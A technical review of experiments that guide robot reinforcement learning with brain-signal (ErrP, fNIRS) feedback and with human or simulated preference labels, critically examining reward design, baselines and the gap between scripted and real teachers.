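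A classifier has to learn to recognize the response before it can supply any feedback. In the 2019 study, each person wore 64 electrodes and watched the robot move at random for 20 minutes. The robot acted only once every 1.5 seconds so that the response to one action would not overlap with the response to the next. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, determined the right action at each step, and any other action counted as an error. This produced about 800 examples, each pairing the 0.8 seconds of brain activity after an action with a label of "right" or "wrong". A small neural network called EEGNet then learned to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure with about 600 examples.

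The reported accuracies, mostly between 55% and 73%, are hard to interpret because Akinola and colleagues give one figure per person, without separate rates for right and wrong actions. If a robot picks evenly among three actions and only one is right, a classifier that called every action an error would be right 67% of the time but give the robot no useful feedback. The robots did learn from the decoded feedback, though, so it must have carried some information.

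Calibration also requires the right answers in advance, and the program that supplied them had already solved the task. Because the calibration labels contain no errors, each one carries far more information than a label decoded from brain signals. An agent that learned directly from the several hundred calibration labels might therefore have done better than one that learned from the brain signals, but neither study tested this. Akinola and colleagues suggest calibrating on an easier task, such as a smaller room, or having an expert label the actions. Either would make the method useful for tasks that no program can already solve.

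### Navigation in 2019

After calibration, each person watched the robot for another 25 minutes while the classifier converted their brain activity into about 1,000 feedback labels. These labels trained the guide policy, a crude policy that later steers exploration. Its network had 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and three outputs. That gave it only 275 parameters, too few to memorise much of the noise in the labels. The robot always took the action with the highest predicted approval, so the person mostly judged situations that the current policy led to. Training also reused old labels but gave more weight to recent ones. The resulting policy reached the pillar only occasionally.

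Akinola and colleagues first replaced the person with a simulated teacher, a program with access to the right action that gave a wrong verdict 30%, 40% or 45% of the time. They trained ten agents at each error rate. When the verdicts were right at least 60% of the time, agents trained with guidance and the sparse reward learned about as well as agents trained with the dense reward. Agents with only the sparse reward did not learn the task. This held whether the robot always started from the same spot or its start varied within the 20-centimetre square.

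Seven people then replaced the simulated teacher. The guide policy was good enough for the agent to learn the task for the five people whose classifiers were 60% to 67% accurate, but not for the two whose classifiers were 56% and 57% accurate. The agents of the two people with the most accurate classifiers learned fastest and performed best. These results fit the 60% threshold from the simulations, but each person had only a 5-minute test session, about 200 actions, so the difference between 57% and 60% could be chance.

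The dense reward also solved this navigation task, so the experiment is no reason to prefer brain signals where someone can write a good dense reward. On the project's web page, *brain guided rl*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues write that agents trained on dense rewards also struggle, but the simulation results in the paper don't match that description.

### Reaching in 2020

Wang and colleagues then tested a robot arm that has to carry a block around an obstacle to a fixed goal. The best route is about twice as long as in navigation, and the arm has six possible actions, one step in either direction along each of three axes. They kept the limit of 1,000 verdicts and made three changes to use them more efficiently.

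The first was to stop asking about every action. Suppose the arm has learned to move towards the goal but keeps hitting the obstacle. After each collision it returns to the start, and a person who judges every move spends most of their verdicts on the stretch the arm already knows. The new network therefore estimates how much it knows about each action. It outputs two numbers, the evidence $e_g$ that the action is good and the evidence $e_b$ that it is bad, and from these it computes a probability that the action is good and a confidence:

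$$\hat{p} = \frac{e_g + 1}{e_g + e_b + 2}, \qquad c = \frac{e_g + e_b}{e_g + e_b + 2}$$

With no evidence, the probability is ½ and the confidence is 0. With evidence of 3 for and 1 against, both are ⅔. The robot asks for a verdict only if its confidence in the chosen action is below a threshold. For a teacher with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 0.5, so the robot stops asking once the evidence for and against the action adds up to 2. The simulation runs at full speed through familiar stretches and slows down when the person has a decision to judge. A weakness of the confidence formula is that it counts evidence regardless of its direction. Evidence of 5 for and 5 against gives a confidence of 0.83 even though the probability is still ½, so the robot can stop asking about an action on which the verdicts conflict.

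The second change was a "purified buffer", a separate store for verdicts that match the network's own confident prediction. The network trains on this store as well as on the full set. To see why this helps, suppose that a verdict is right with probability $p$ and the network's prediction is right with probability $q$, independently. If the two agree, they are right with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

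For $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.73$ this is 0.80, the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured in the purified buffer with a 60% teacher. With a 70% teacher they measured 88%. The independence assumption is approximate, because the network learned from the same verdicts. If a person consistently misjudges some action, the network learns the mistake and the filter keeps the verdicts that repeat it.

The third change was to have the agent copy its better past attempts. PPO learns from recent attempts and then discards them, so without copying, a rare success could soon lose its influence. The agent copies an attempt in proportion to how far its return exceeds the return the agent expects. If the agent expects −4 and a guided attempt earned 8, it copies that attempt strongly. Once it expects more than 8, it ignores the attempt, so it doesn't keep copying the guide's clumsy routes.

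With simulated teachers, most guided agents learned the reaching task. They needed 1,000 verdicts when the teacher was 60% accurate but only 300 when it was 70% accurate. This is close to the fourfold saving that theory predicts when a teacher's advantage over guessing doubles, here from 10 to 20 percentage points. Most agents trained on the sparse reward alone struggled, and all those trained on the dense reward failed. In navigation, the new method also learned a better final policy than the 2019 method.

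Wang and colleagues then removed one component at a time in the reaching task. Without active querying, the robot asked for feedback at every move, and the guide policy's score fell by 55% with the 60% accurate teacher and by 43% with the 70% accurate teacher. Without the purified buffer, it fell by 23% and 40%, respectively. With the 60% teacher, the agent without active querying ended up close to the agent that had no human feedback, so a thousand noisy judgments asked for this way were nearly useless over a route of about 40 steps. The researchers did not remove the copying of past attempts, which the reward-only agents also used.

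Six people gave real feedback on the reaching task, and the feedback from four of them was good enough to guide learning. For the other two, the classifier was right only about 51% of the time. Feedback from one of the four successful participants was so noisy that the guide policy was poor, but the final agent still performed optimally.

| | Navigation, 2019 | Reaching, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on the best route | 17–19 | 33–41 |
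| Steps allowed | 120 | 80 |
| Time each person gave | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Accuracy of simulated teachers | 55%, 60%, 70% | 60%, 70% |
| People whose feedback worked | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Sparse reward alone | Did not learn | Most runs struggled |
| Dense reward | Solved the task | SPL of 0 in every run |

Wang and colleagues conclude in their discussion that learning from sparse "or even rich rewards" fails to finish the task. This is true of their reaching task, but the dense reward worked well in their navigation task.

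### Why standing still can pay better than trying

Success was rare for the reward-only agents, and in the reaching task the penalties also favored staying away from the obstacle, which the goal lies behind. The agent loses 0.05 points per step and 5 for a collision, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. An arm that moves back and forth in open space until its 80 steps run out loses 4 points, while one that collides loses at least 5. Until the agent has found the goal, avoiding the obstacle is therefore the best policy it knows.

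A route of 37 steps to the goal earns 10 − 36 × 0.05 = 8.2. Suppose that an arm trying to get past the obstacle either succeeds with that score or collides on its 21st step. If it succeeds with probability $p$, trying beats waiting only when

$$8.2p - 6(1 - p) > -4$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 14%. An untrained agent succeeds far less often than that. Copying past attempts may even make things worse, because an agent that expects to lose 5 will treat an attempt that lost only 4 as an example to follow.

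For the 2019 navigation task, the answer depends on the discount factor. Each step costs 1 and a collision costs 100, so without discounting a robot that turns on the spot for all 120 steps loses 120. It would do better to crash at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, turning on the spot costs only

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{120}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 70$$

while a collision costs 100 no matter when it happens, because the delay saves exactly as much as the extra steps cost. The order switches at a discount factor of about 0.997. Neither study reports the value it used.

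| Outcome | Navigation 2019, no discount | Navigation 2019, γ = 0.99 | Reaching 2020, no discount | Reaching 2020, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until time runs out | −120 | −70 | −4 | −2.8 |
| Collide on step 1 | −100 | −100 | −5 | −5 |
| Collide on step 21 | −120 | −100 | −6 | −5 |
| Reach the goal in 18 or 37 steps | 83 | 69 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

This fits Akinola and colleagues' 2019 observation that agents trained on the sparse reward alone either failed to avoid obstacles or failed to advance towards the goal. It also means that these experiments don't isolate the effect of sparsity. Neither study varied the collision penalty or the time limit, and a smaller penalty or a longer limit would have given the reaching agent less incentive to hold back.

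The dense reward in the reaching task makes hovering even more attractive. It replaces the penalty of 0.05 per step with 0.01 times the distance to the goal in metres. The workspace measures 0.5 by 1 by 0.675 metres, so the arm is never more than 1.3 metres from the goal and the penalty never exceeds 0.013 per step. If the arm stops in front of the obstacle, 0.3 metres short of the goal, it loses 0.003 per step, or 0.24 over the whole episode. The penalty for a collision is presumably still 5, since the formula applies only to steps without a collision. Without a bonus for arriving, getting past the obstacle would improve the total reward by at most 0.24, less than the 0.25 the arm would lose on average from a 5% risk of collision. A bonus would change the best policy, but only an agent that had reached the goal could learn about it. Going around the obstacle also takes the arm further from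 the goal for a while, so the first steps of the detour bring a lower reward than staying put.

In navigation, Wang and colleagues used the same coefficient of 0.01, but distances there are several times larger. A robot that waits 5 metres from the pillar for 120 steps accumulates a distance penalty of 6 points, more than the penalty for a collision. This difference in scale may partly explain why the same dense reward worked for navigation but failed for reaching. The failure is therefore evidence only against this formula. A reward for the change in distance, scaled to the size of the workspace, would have been a fairer baseline and, if end states were handled correctly, would not have changed which policy is best.

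In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator. They looked for the brain's response to surprising events, such as the car in front braking suddenly, rather than for ErrPs. A network learned to predict from camera images whether a scene would provoke a strong response, and a self-driving agent received a penalty in proportion to the prediction. This penalty alone would favour not driving, because a parked car would rarely get into such scenes, but the full reward function has a separate term for idling, as well as terms for collisions and the gap to the car in front. The researchers report that the predicted brain response improved collision avoidance, and the agent needed no brain recordings while it trained.

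### How large was the search problem?

The reaching task sounds much harder than navigation because the arm moves in three dimensions. But each action moves it by a fixed amount along one axis, so it can only be at one of 21 × 21 × 11 = 4,851 points. The goal and the obstacle never move, and the arm observes its own coordinates. A program could store a value for every point and action in a table with 29,106 entries. At 80 steps per attempt, the R-MAX bound for directed search is

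$$4{,}851 \times 6 \times 80 \approx 2.3 \text{ million steps}$$

That is a worst case, and it is feasible in simulation. The sparse-reward agents had no such method and relied on PPO's largely random exploration. Neither Columbia study tried a novelty bonus or hindsight relabelling. The results therefore show that human feedback beats random exploration on these tasks, but not whether it beats a good exploration method.

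### Feedback for a task the decoder has not seen

Xu and colleagues criticised earlier ErrP experiments for calibrating the decoder on the task the agent was supposed to learn, since this uses knowledge the agent isn't meant to have. In their own experiment, five people watched a program play three simple games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding the way through a 10 by 10 maze. A decoder trained on one game could label actions in another without retraining.

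They then tried two ways of using the labels. In the simpler one, the person watches the agent throughout training and the system subtracts a penalty whenever an ErrP appears. This speeds up learning but takes far too much of the person's time. In the other, the person watches a limited number of complete games before training, and the system fits a function to the labels that estimates how good each action is. This function becomes an additional reward, whose weight after $e$ episodes is $3e^{-e/80}$. The weight falls from 3 to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240, so wrong labels lose their influence. Xu and colleagues report that learning was 2.25 times as fast as without feedback, with 75.56% fewer requests for labels.

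Some of this gain may come from the choice of games that people watched. These games came from Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many continuations and returns to the promising ones. The search used the same win-or-lose reward as the agent and balanced routes that had worked against unexplored ones, so it had already done part of the exploration before people watched the games. Separating the two contributions would require giving an agent the same recorded games without the human feedback.

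Xu and colleagues also asked whether people could give feedback by pressing a key instead. They collected 281 responses from online workers, who judged each move of an agent that was right 80% of the time. With 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly marked 74.1% of the right moves and 53.4% of the wrong ones. With half a second, the figures fell to 56.4% and 21.6%. The researchers conclude that brain signals give more accurate labels and are faster and more comfortable.

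The comparison is not very fair to key presses, because the online workers were unsupervised, while the participants with electrodes had researchers present. Many workers ignored a large share of the moves. The figures above exclude those who responded to fewer than half, who made up a quarter of participants at the slowest speed and 43% at the fastest. Even so, the remaining workers' accuracy at the slowest speed, averaged over right and wrong moves, was about 64%. That is similar to the accuracy of the brain-signal decoders that worked for Akinola and colleagues, though on a different task. The workers also responded within about half a second, less than the 0.8 seconds of recording that the EEG classifier uses. It's therefore unclear whether electrodes are worth the trouble for people who can press a button, though the case for them is stronger for people who cannot move or speak.

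### Recordings in place of an observer

In newer experiments, nobody watches the agent. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a loaf of bread. The brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot make errors in an earlier experiment. For each person, a decoder trained on the other 11 estimated the probability $p$ that a stretch of recording contained an ErrP. The agent received $1 - p$ times a weight, plus a sparse reward for success and a penalty for collisions.

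Kim, Shin and Lee trained agents for 150,000 steps, with five runs for each person's recordings. In the last third of training, agents with brain feedback succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% for agents with a dense reward and 0% for agents with only the sparse reward. They call the brain feedback comparable to the dense reward, which is generous for a gap of 15 percentage points, although results varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain. The dense reward was based on closeness to a known ideal path, so it too depended on someone having solved the task. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, presents the same experiment and success rates, so it doesn't count as a replication.

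The main uncertainty is how the recordings relate to the arm's moves. The people in the dataset never saw this arm, so their brain activity contains no judgement of its actions. Kim, Shin and Lee describe feeding the decoder a stream of time-aligned recordings but give no rule for matching them to the moves. If the recordings weren't matched to the moves, the feedback was noise, and it's hard to see how noise could raise success from 0% to 39%. More likely, a program decided whether each move was right and picked a recording of the corresponding kind. In that case, the system was a simulated teacher whose errors came from a real brain-signal decoder. Such a teacher is more realistic than one that flips its answers at random, but it still relies on a program to judge the moves. Repeating the experiment with shuffled recordings would show whether the matching matters.

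*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up study, used the same dataset and a similar task, in which a seven-jointed arm reaches for an object and carries it to a goal area among obstacles. Training ran longer, for 250,000 steps, and the agents with only the sparse reward succeeded 22% of the time. This suggests that some of the earlier contrast between 39% and 0% came from stopping training early, though the setups differ in other ways too.

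The follow-up adds $\alpha(0.5 - p)$ to the reward, so that a likely error gives a penalty and an uncertain reading gives almost nothing. The result depends strongly on the weight $\alpha$:

| Feedback weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 2.41 |
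| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the agent did worse than with no feedback. Kim, Shin and Jang think that a high weight amplifies the decoder's errors and makes the arm overcautious, which would also explain the low number of collisions. They conclude that small and moderate weights reduce collisions too, but the average number rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2. Success rates had standard deviations of around 0.4, so the differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance. Kim, Shin and Jang also used the same experiments to choose the best weight, which tends to overstate its performance.

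The earlier study by Kim, Shin and Lee found the opposite pattern. Of the three weights they tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the highest worked best. The change from $1 - p$ to $0.5 - p$ can't explain this if all episodes have the same length, because it only subtracts a constant from every step. A designer therefore can't expect a weight that works well in one task to work in another, and searching for a new one takes training runs and possibly more human feedback. The Columbia method has no such weight because its reward contains no human signal, but the designer still has to decide how long the guide policy stays in control.

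### A baseline with hindsight relabelling

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) compared brain feedback with a baseline that can learn from sparse rewards without it. A simulated robot arm had to find a cube on a table, pick it up and place it. The baseline combined DDPG with hindsight relabelling and a rule for replaying the most informative experiences more often, which had already succeeded on this task.

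The brain recordings used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow with light. It responds more slowly than EEG but shows more precisely where the activity occurs. The recordings came from the dataset in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, for which Santaniello, Russell and colleagues had 25 people watch or control agents in three settings, including a robot arm. Data from 21 people were available for the robot experiment. Unlike in the Kim studies, each piece of brain activity corresponded to a known action by the same kind of robot on the same task. A decoder estimated from the brain activity whether the action was good, and the agent received both the actions and the estimates. The baseline agent received the same recorded actions without the estimates, so the comparison isolates the decoder's contribution.

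Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference. Using the signal to decide which experiences to replay gave a modest improvement. The largest gain came from adjusting the Q-values, the agent's estimates of the return from each action. Santaniello and colleagues suggest that this works best because it affects the policy most directly. The signal helped only early in training, until the agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts.

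To check that the decoder's output was responsible for the gains, the researchers flipped a growing share of its answers at random. The gains from adjusting the Q-values shrank towards the baseline, while the agents whose reward included the signal performed as before. This is good evidence that the decoded labels mattered, but weaker evidence that the brain activity did. The researchers computed the "good" and "not good" labels from a near-optimal policy and trained the decoders on data from all available participants. If the recordings they replayed to the robot were among the training data, the decoder may have partly memorized the right answers instead of decoding them from brain activity. The adjustment to the Q-values also requires the designers to supply a typical value for good and bad actions.

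## Experiments with simulated teachers, and checks against real people

In most experiments on learning from human feedback, a program gives the feedback. *PrefCLM* (2024) describes the usual setup for preferences, in which researchers write a reward function and the program picks whichever stretch of behaviour earns more reward. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their method with people other than the authors, and only 41% of those studies included non-experts.

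### Why a program takes the teacher's place

Experiments use programs as teachers mainly because labeling takes people too long. Schiavi and colleagues averaged five training runs for each setting and considered it impractical to have people label them all. One of their navigation agents needed roughly 4,000 good-or-bad labels, which would take more than five hours at the pace they later gave relative feedback by hand. Programs also give the same answers every time, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* cites reproducibility as a reason for using them.

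Simulated teachers also make agents easier to evaluate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for preference learning, point out that researchers can't check how well an agent satisfies a person's reward function because they can't see it. If a program derives its preferences from a known reward, researchers can add up the reward the agent earns.

However, a simulated teacher needs information a person may not have. For navigation, Schiavi and colleagues used a probabilistic roadmap, a planner that scatters points over the free space, connects those with a clear line between them and searches the network for a path. The planner needs to know where the obstacles are, while the robot has only its laser scan. For billiards, the teacher was an agent that had already learned the game by reinforcement learning without guidance. Experiments like these measure how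 many answers a method needs from a competent teacher, but they give little evidence about tasks that nobody has solved yet.

### Relative feedback for a walking robot

The four-legged robot of Schiavi and colleagues has to walk 5 to 15 metres to a goal without hitting anything. It first acts at random while the teacher labels its actions "clockwise", "counterclockwise" or "already optimal". A network $\phi$ learns to predict the correction for any state $s$ and action $a$, and applies it repeatedly:

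$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

The correction stops when the action barely changes or after a maximum number of steps. During reinforcement learning, the network corrects the robot's actions in every second episode, then stops after a set number of episodes. The reward stays sparse throughout, so the labels only guide exploration.

The robot did not learn effectively from the sparse reward alone. It did learn with guidance, but it needed almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels as relative ones ("clockwise or counterclockwise"). Part of that gap arises because the program marked an action as good only if it was within 20 degrees of the right direction, which is true of one random action in nine. If the actions are random, such a label carries about 0.5 bits, while a relative label carries at least 1. This accounts for a factor of two or three, and the rest is probably due to how easily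 a network learns from each kind of label.

A fixed rule with no labels, "walk towards the goal", did about as well as guidance from demonstrations, which had needed the fewest labels. The robot observes the direction of the goal, so a programmer could write this rule in one line. Following it half the time evidently brings the robot to the goal often enough for Q-learning to learn the rest, including how to avoid obstacles. The unguided agent fails mostly because random movements don't keep going in one direction for 10 metres. In the experiment, either a few hundred labels or the one-line rule was enough to fix this. A maze where the direct route leads into dead ends would be a better test of what a teacher adds.

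In the billiards task, relative feedback beat the simple rule "hit the closest ball", so the labels taught the agent something less obvious than that rule. With 500 to 1,000 labels, the agent needed about a third fewer training steps than without guidance. But this result doesn't show whether feedback helps over long horizons, because Schiavi and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 and the agent treated every shot as a separate task.

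They also used relative feedback to correct policies that had finished training. After they rotated the laser scan by 15 degrees, the robot's success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. About 500 more labels taught the robot to pass obstacles on a chosen side, a preference the sparse reward doesn't encode. It did so in 96% of cases, with no loss of success.

Feedback did not help when they moved the robot to a very different environment, with doorways, thin obstacles and narrow corridors:

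| Correction in the new environment | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 4% |
| Learned from labels, up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Learned from labels, up to 180° | 61% | 21% |
| Planner's own corrections, up to 60° | 73% | 3% |
| Planner's own corrections, up to 180° | 93% | 3% |

Schiavi and colleagues call the learned corrections "human feedback refinement", but they write that programs supplied the labels in every experiment except the last. The teacher was therefore probably the same planner that reached 93% when it corrected the robot directly. If so, the labels were correct, and the problem was in learning from them. One likely reason is that when the correct direction is almost behind the robot, a tiny change in position switches the label from "clockwise" to "counterclockwise".

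In the last experiment, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves and used them to train a policy in simulation. The policy then steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes, which shows that the method works with human labels. They did not report a success rate or compare the result with a policy trained on the planner's labels, so it is unclear how much human error hurts performance.

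### Comparisons that choose where to explore

In HuGE, the method of Torne and colleagues, the teacher has the easier task of picking which of two states the agent has visited is closer to the goal. A network learns an estimated distance $d(s, g)$ from state $s$ to goal $g$ by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices, with $-d(s, g)$ in place of the reward.

At the start of each attempt, the agent picks a "breadcrumb", a state it has visited before, with probability

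$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s, g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s', g)}}$$

where the sum runs over the visited states and $\alpha$ sets how far to trust the estimates. If two states have estimated distances of 1 and 3, the closer one is about seven times as likely to be picked at $\alpha = 1$ and equally likely at $\alpha = 0$. The agent uses its current policy to return to the breadcrumb. Once it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it moves at random for a while and so discovers new states beyond the old ones.

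The policy learns from these attempts by hindsight relabelling. If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and was in state $s_{t+h}$ $h$ steps later, then $a_t$ is treated as a correct action for getting from $s_t$ to $s_{t+h}$. An attempt of 50 steps yields 1,275 such examples, and the policy learns to reproduce their actions by ordinary supervised learning, not by maximising the teacher's approval. The aim is to be at the goal when the attempt ends, so an "optimal" policy gets there reliably but not necessarily quickly.

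Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on two navigation tasks and four robot-arm tasks. A program compared states by using a hand-written formula for the remaining distance. The table gives the average distance from the goal after training, in units that differ between tasks:

| Task | Steps per attempt | HuGE | Relabelling only | Comparisons as reward | PPO, sparse reward | PPO, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
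| Cross four rooms | 50 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Cross a large maze | 250 | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Push a puck around two walls | 100 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Open three things in a kitchen | 100 | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 7.63 | 2.84 |
| Stack three blocks in order | 10 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Build a castle from four blocks | 12 | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.75 |

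PPO with the sparse reward hardly ever received a reward. Relabelling alone failed because the agent learned only about places it had already reached and generalised badly from them. In a maze of rooms, for example, it headed for the goal in a straight line and got stuck against a wall. Agents that maximised a reward learned from the comparisons tended to get stuck at places that the network wrongly rated as better than everything around them.

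The dense reward solved both navigation tasks, so those results don't support using a teacher. It failed on the arm tasks, which Torne and colleagues attribute to not having tuned the formula. HuGE did well with the same untuned formula because it used the formula only to choose where to explore. They also ran HuGE with the true distance formula in place of the learned one. This version needed no labels and got about as close to the goals, so someone who can write the simulated teacher doesn't need its answers. The experiment still shows that yes-or-no comparisons lose very little of the information in the formula.

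A novelty-seeking baseline, which returned to rarely visited states and explored from there, ended at an average distance of 0.13 from the goal in the four-room task, much closer than the other methods that worked without a teacher or a dense reward. It took longer than HuGE because it explored in every direction. It ran only on this task, so we don't know how it would have done on the harder ones. *MENTOR* (2024) uses comparisons, mostly from a script, to choose intermediate goals in a four-room task and five arm tasks. Its agent learned faster than one using hindsight relabelling, but it also received a novelty bonus that the relabelling baseline lacked, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

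Torne and colleagues ran HuGE on the four-room task, asking for comparisons after every episode or after every 15, 100 or 500 episodes. Asking less often reduced the total number of labels but increased the number of steps the agent needed. Asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for 100, but asking for one was clearly worse. Asking rarely makes sense in simulation, where extra steps are easy to run. On a physical robot, extra labels may be preferable to extra hours of wear.

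HuGE's learned distance estimate also reduced the number of labels it needed. An earlier method, DDL, has the teacher directly pick the state to explore from and doesn't generalise from that choice. HuGE needed 40% to 59% fewer labels than DDL, and when the teacher answered only every 500 episodes, three of DDL's four runs failed.

To imitate an unreliable teacher, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances before the program compared them. The agent took longer but still learned the task. If a noise level of 1 means a standard deviation of 1 on each distance, then at that level the program would correctly compare two states one room apart about 64% of the time. Akinola and colleagues' guided agents still learned at a similar accuracy. In both cases the errors were random, so more answers could average them out.

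### People and robots in the HuGE experiments

Torne and colleagues then had 109 people in 13 countries label the kitchen task through a web page. They gave 2,678 labels, about 25 each, and most people finished in under two minutes. The agent learned better from their labels than from the program's. It also did better than an agent trained on 1,670 labels from four people, but it had more labels to learn from, so the variety of annotators may not explain the difference.

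Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contain more information than the team's simple distance formula. This is plausible because the formula considers only the next object to open and the arm's distance from it. The annotators weren't experts, but their instructions included a list of the three things to open and a video of a successful attempt. They were also unpaid acquaintances of the research team's collaborators, and may have been more careful than strangers on a crowdsourcing site.

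The team also trained a physical robot arm, mounted on a mobile base, on two tasks. It learned to pick up and move socks from about 130 comparisons over 20 hours of training (30 hours according to the paper's appendix), and to draw the letter U from 150 comparisons over 6 hours. One person labeled the comparisons for each task.

Both runs began with five imperfect demonstrations, which trained the policy and the distance estimate. Later states in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal, so every pair of states yields a comparison without further human input. A drawing attempt lasts 12 steps, so five demonstrations supply about 390 comparisons, more than twice as many as the person gave. Torne and colleagues didn't run the robot without the human comparisons or with the demonstrations alone. In simulation, on the four-room task, imitating five demonstrations left the agent 0.45 from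 the goal on average, and adding HuGE reduced this to 0.04.

### Teachers that err, skip or forget

Real people make more kinds of mistakes than random ones. Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher, which always prefers the clip with more total reward, and change one thing at a time:

| Teacher | What it does |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close calls |
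| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, even on obvious pairs |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Answers "equal" if the clips are about equally good |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The short-sighted teacher multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight and the first step has almost none. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts these five models for its robustness tests.

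Lee and colleagues trained two preference-learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Both did fairly well when every answer was correct, but often did poorly with the noisy teacher and the mistaken teacher. Skipped questions and "equal" answers didn't cause this problem. On the hardest walking task, the algorithms even did better with them than with a full set of perfect answers, presumably because forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips teaches the network a difference that doesn't matter. Skipping could also have helped in the kitchen task, where annotators could click "I don't know". Lee and colleagues also plot results for the short-sighted teacher, but don't list it among those that caused poor performance.

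Wrong answers did a lot of damage in *B-Pref* at a rate of only 10%, whereas the brain-signal experiments of Akinola and colleagues succeeded with 40%. The tasks differ, but the way the feedback was used may also explain the gap. The agents in *B-Pref* maximise a reward learned from the answers, while those of Akinola and colleagues used the feedback only to guide exploration.

The effect of short-sightedness should depend on what the teacher is asked to compare. A person comparing two clips of a robot rounding an obstacle may forget a collision at the start of one. In HuGE, people compare two still images, so there is nothing to forget. But people can also be short-sighted about space. In a maze, the state that looks closer to the goal may be on the wrong side of a wall, and most people would make the same mistake each time. None of the five simulated teachers makes this kind of consistent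 error, and neither does a program that adds random noise to the true distance.

*B-Pref* also leaves out sparse rewards, because Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid adding a separate exploration problem. A sparse reward can't rank failed attempts, so a simulated teacher for sparse-reward tasks needs a measure of progress that the agent's own reward doesn't provide.

### Real labels against scripted ones

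Studies that used the same learning method with human and synthetic labels mostly found small differences, with some large exceptions. An early exception is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which agents did worse with human labels than with synthetic ones. The researchers found that people had mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When they added errors to the synthetic labels at the same rate, it made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random exploration rarely finds any reward. This suggests that tests on easy tasks can underestimate the harm human error does on hard ones.

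The largest comparison on navigation is in *Uni-RLHF* (2024). About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics compared clips, including some from six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of three sizes. With the most reliable of three learning algorithms, the average score across the six datasets was 56 with the workers' labels, 58 to 59 with scripted labels and 57 with the task's own reward. With a second algorithm, the workers' labels beat the scripted ones by 5 to 8 points.

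The researchers controlled the quality of those labels by showing the workers five worked examples and discarding labels from anyone who did badly on questions with known answers. On a driving task, this raised agreement with experts to 98%. A robot's owner who answers a few questions at home will not go through this process. The agents also learned from existing recordings and never explored for themselves, so the comparison doesn't test whether people can help an agent find a goal it has never reached.

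*PrefMoE* (2026) reports that, on one of the larger mazes, reward models that evaluate each step in isolation scored near zero with crowd labels, even after a filter removed suspect ones. Models that took the preceding steps into account did much better. People judge a clip as a whole, so a model without memory may be unable to represent their reasons. However, a model without memory in *Uni-RLHF* scored about 50 on a maze of the same type, so the choice of learning algorithm must matter as well.

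In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven walking and arm tasks was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Nearly all of the drop came from two versions of one walking task, and the score on one of them fell from 108 to 91, much more than the average did.

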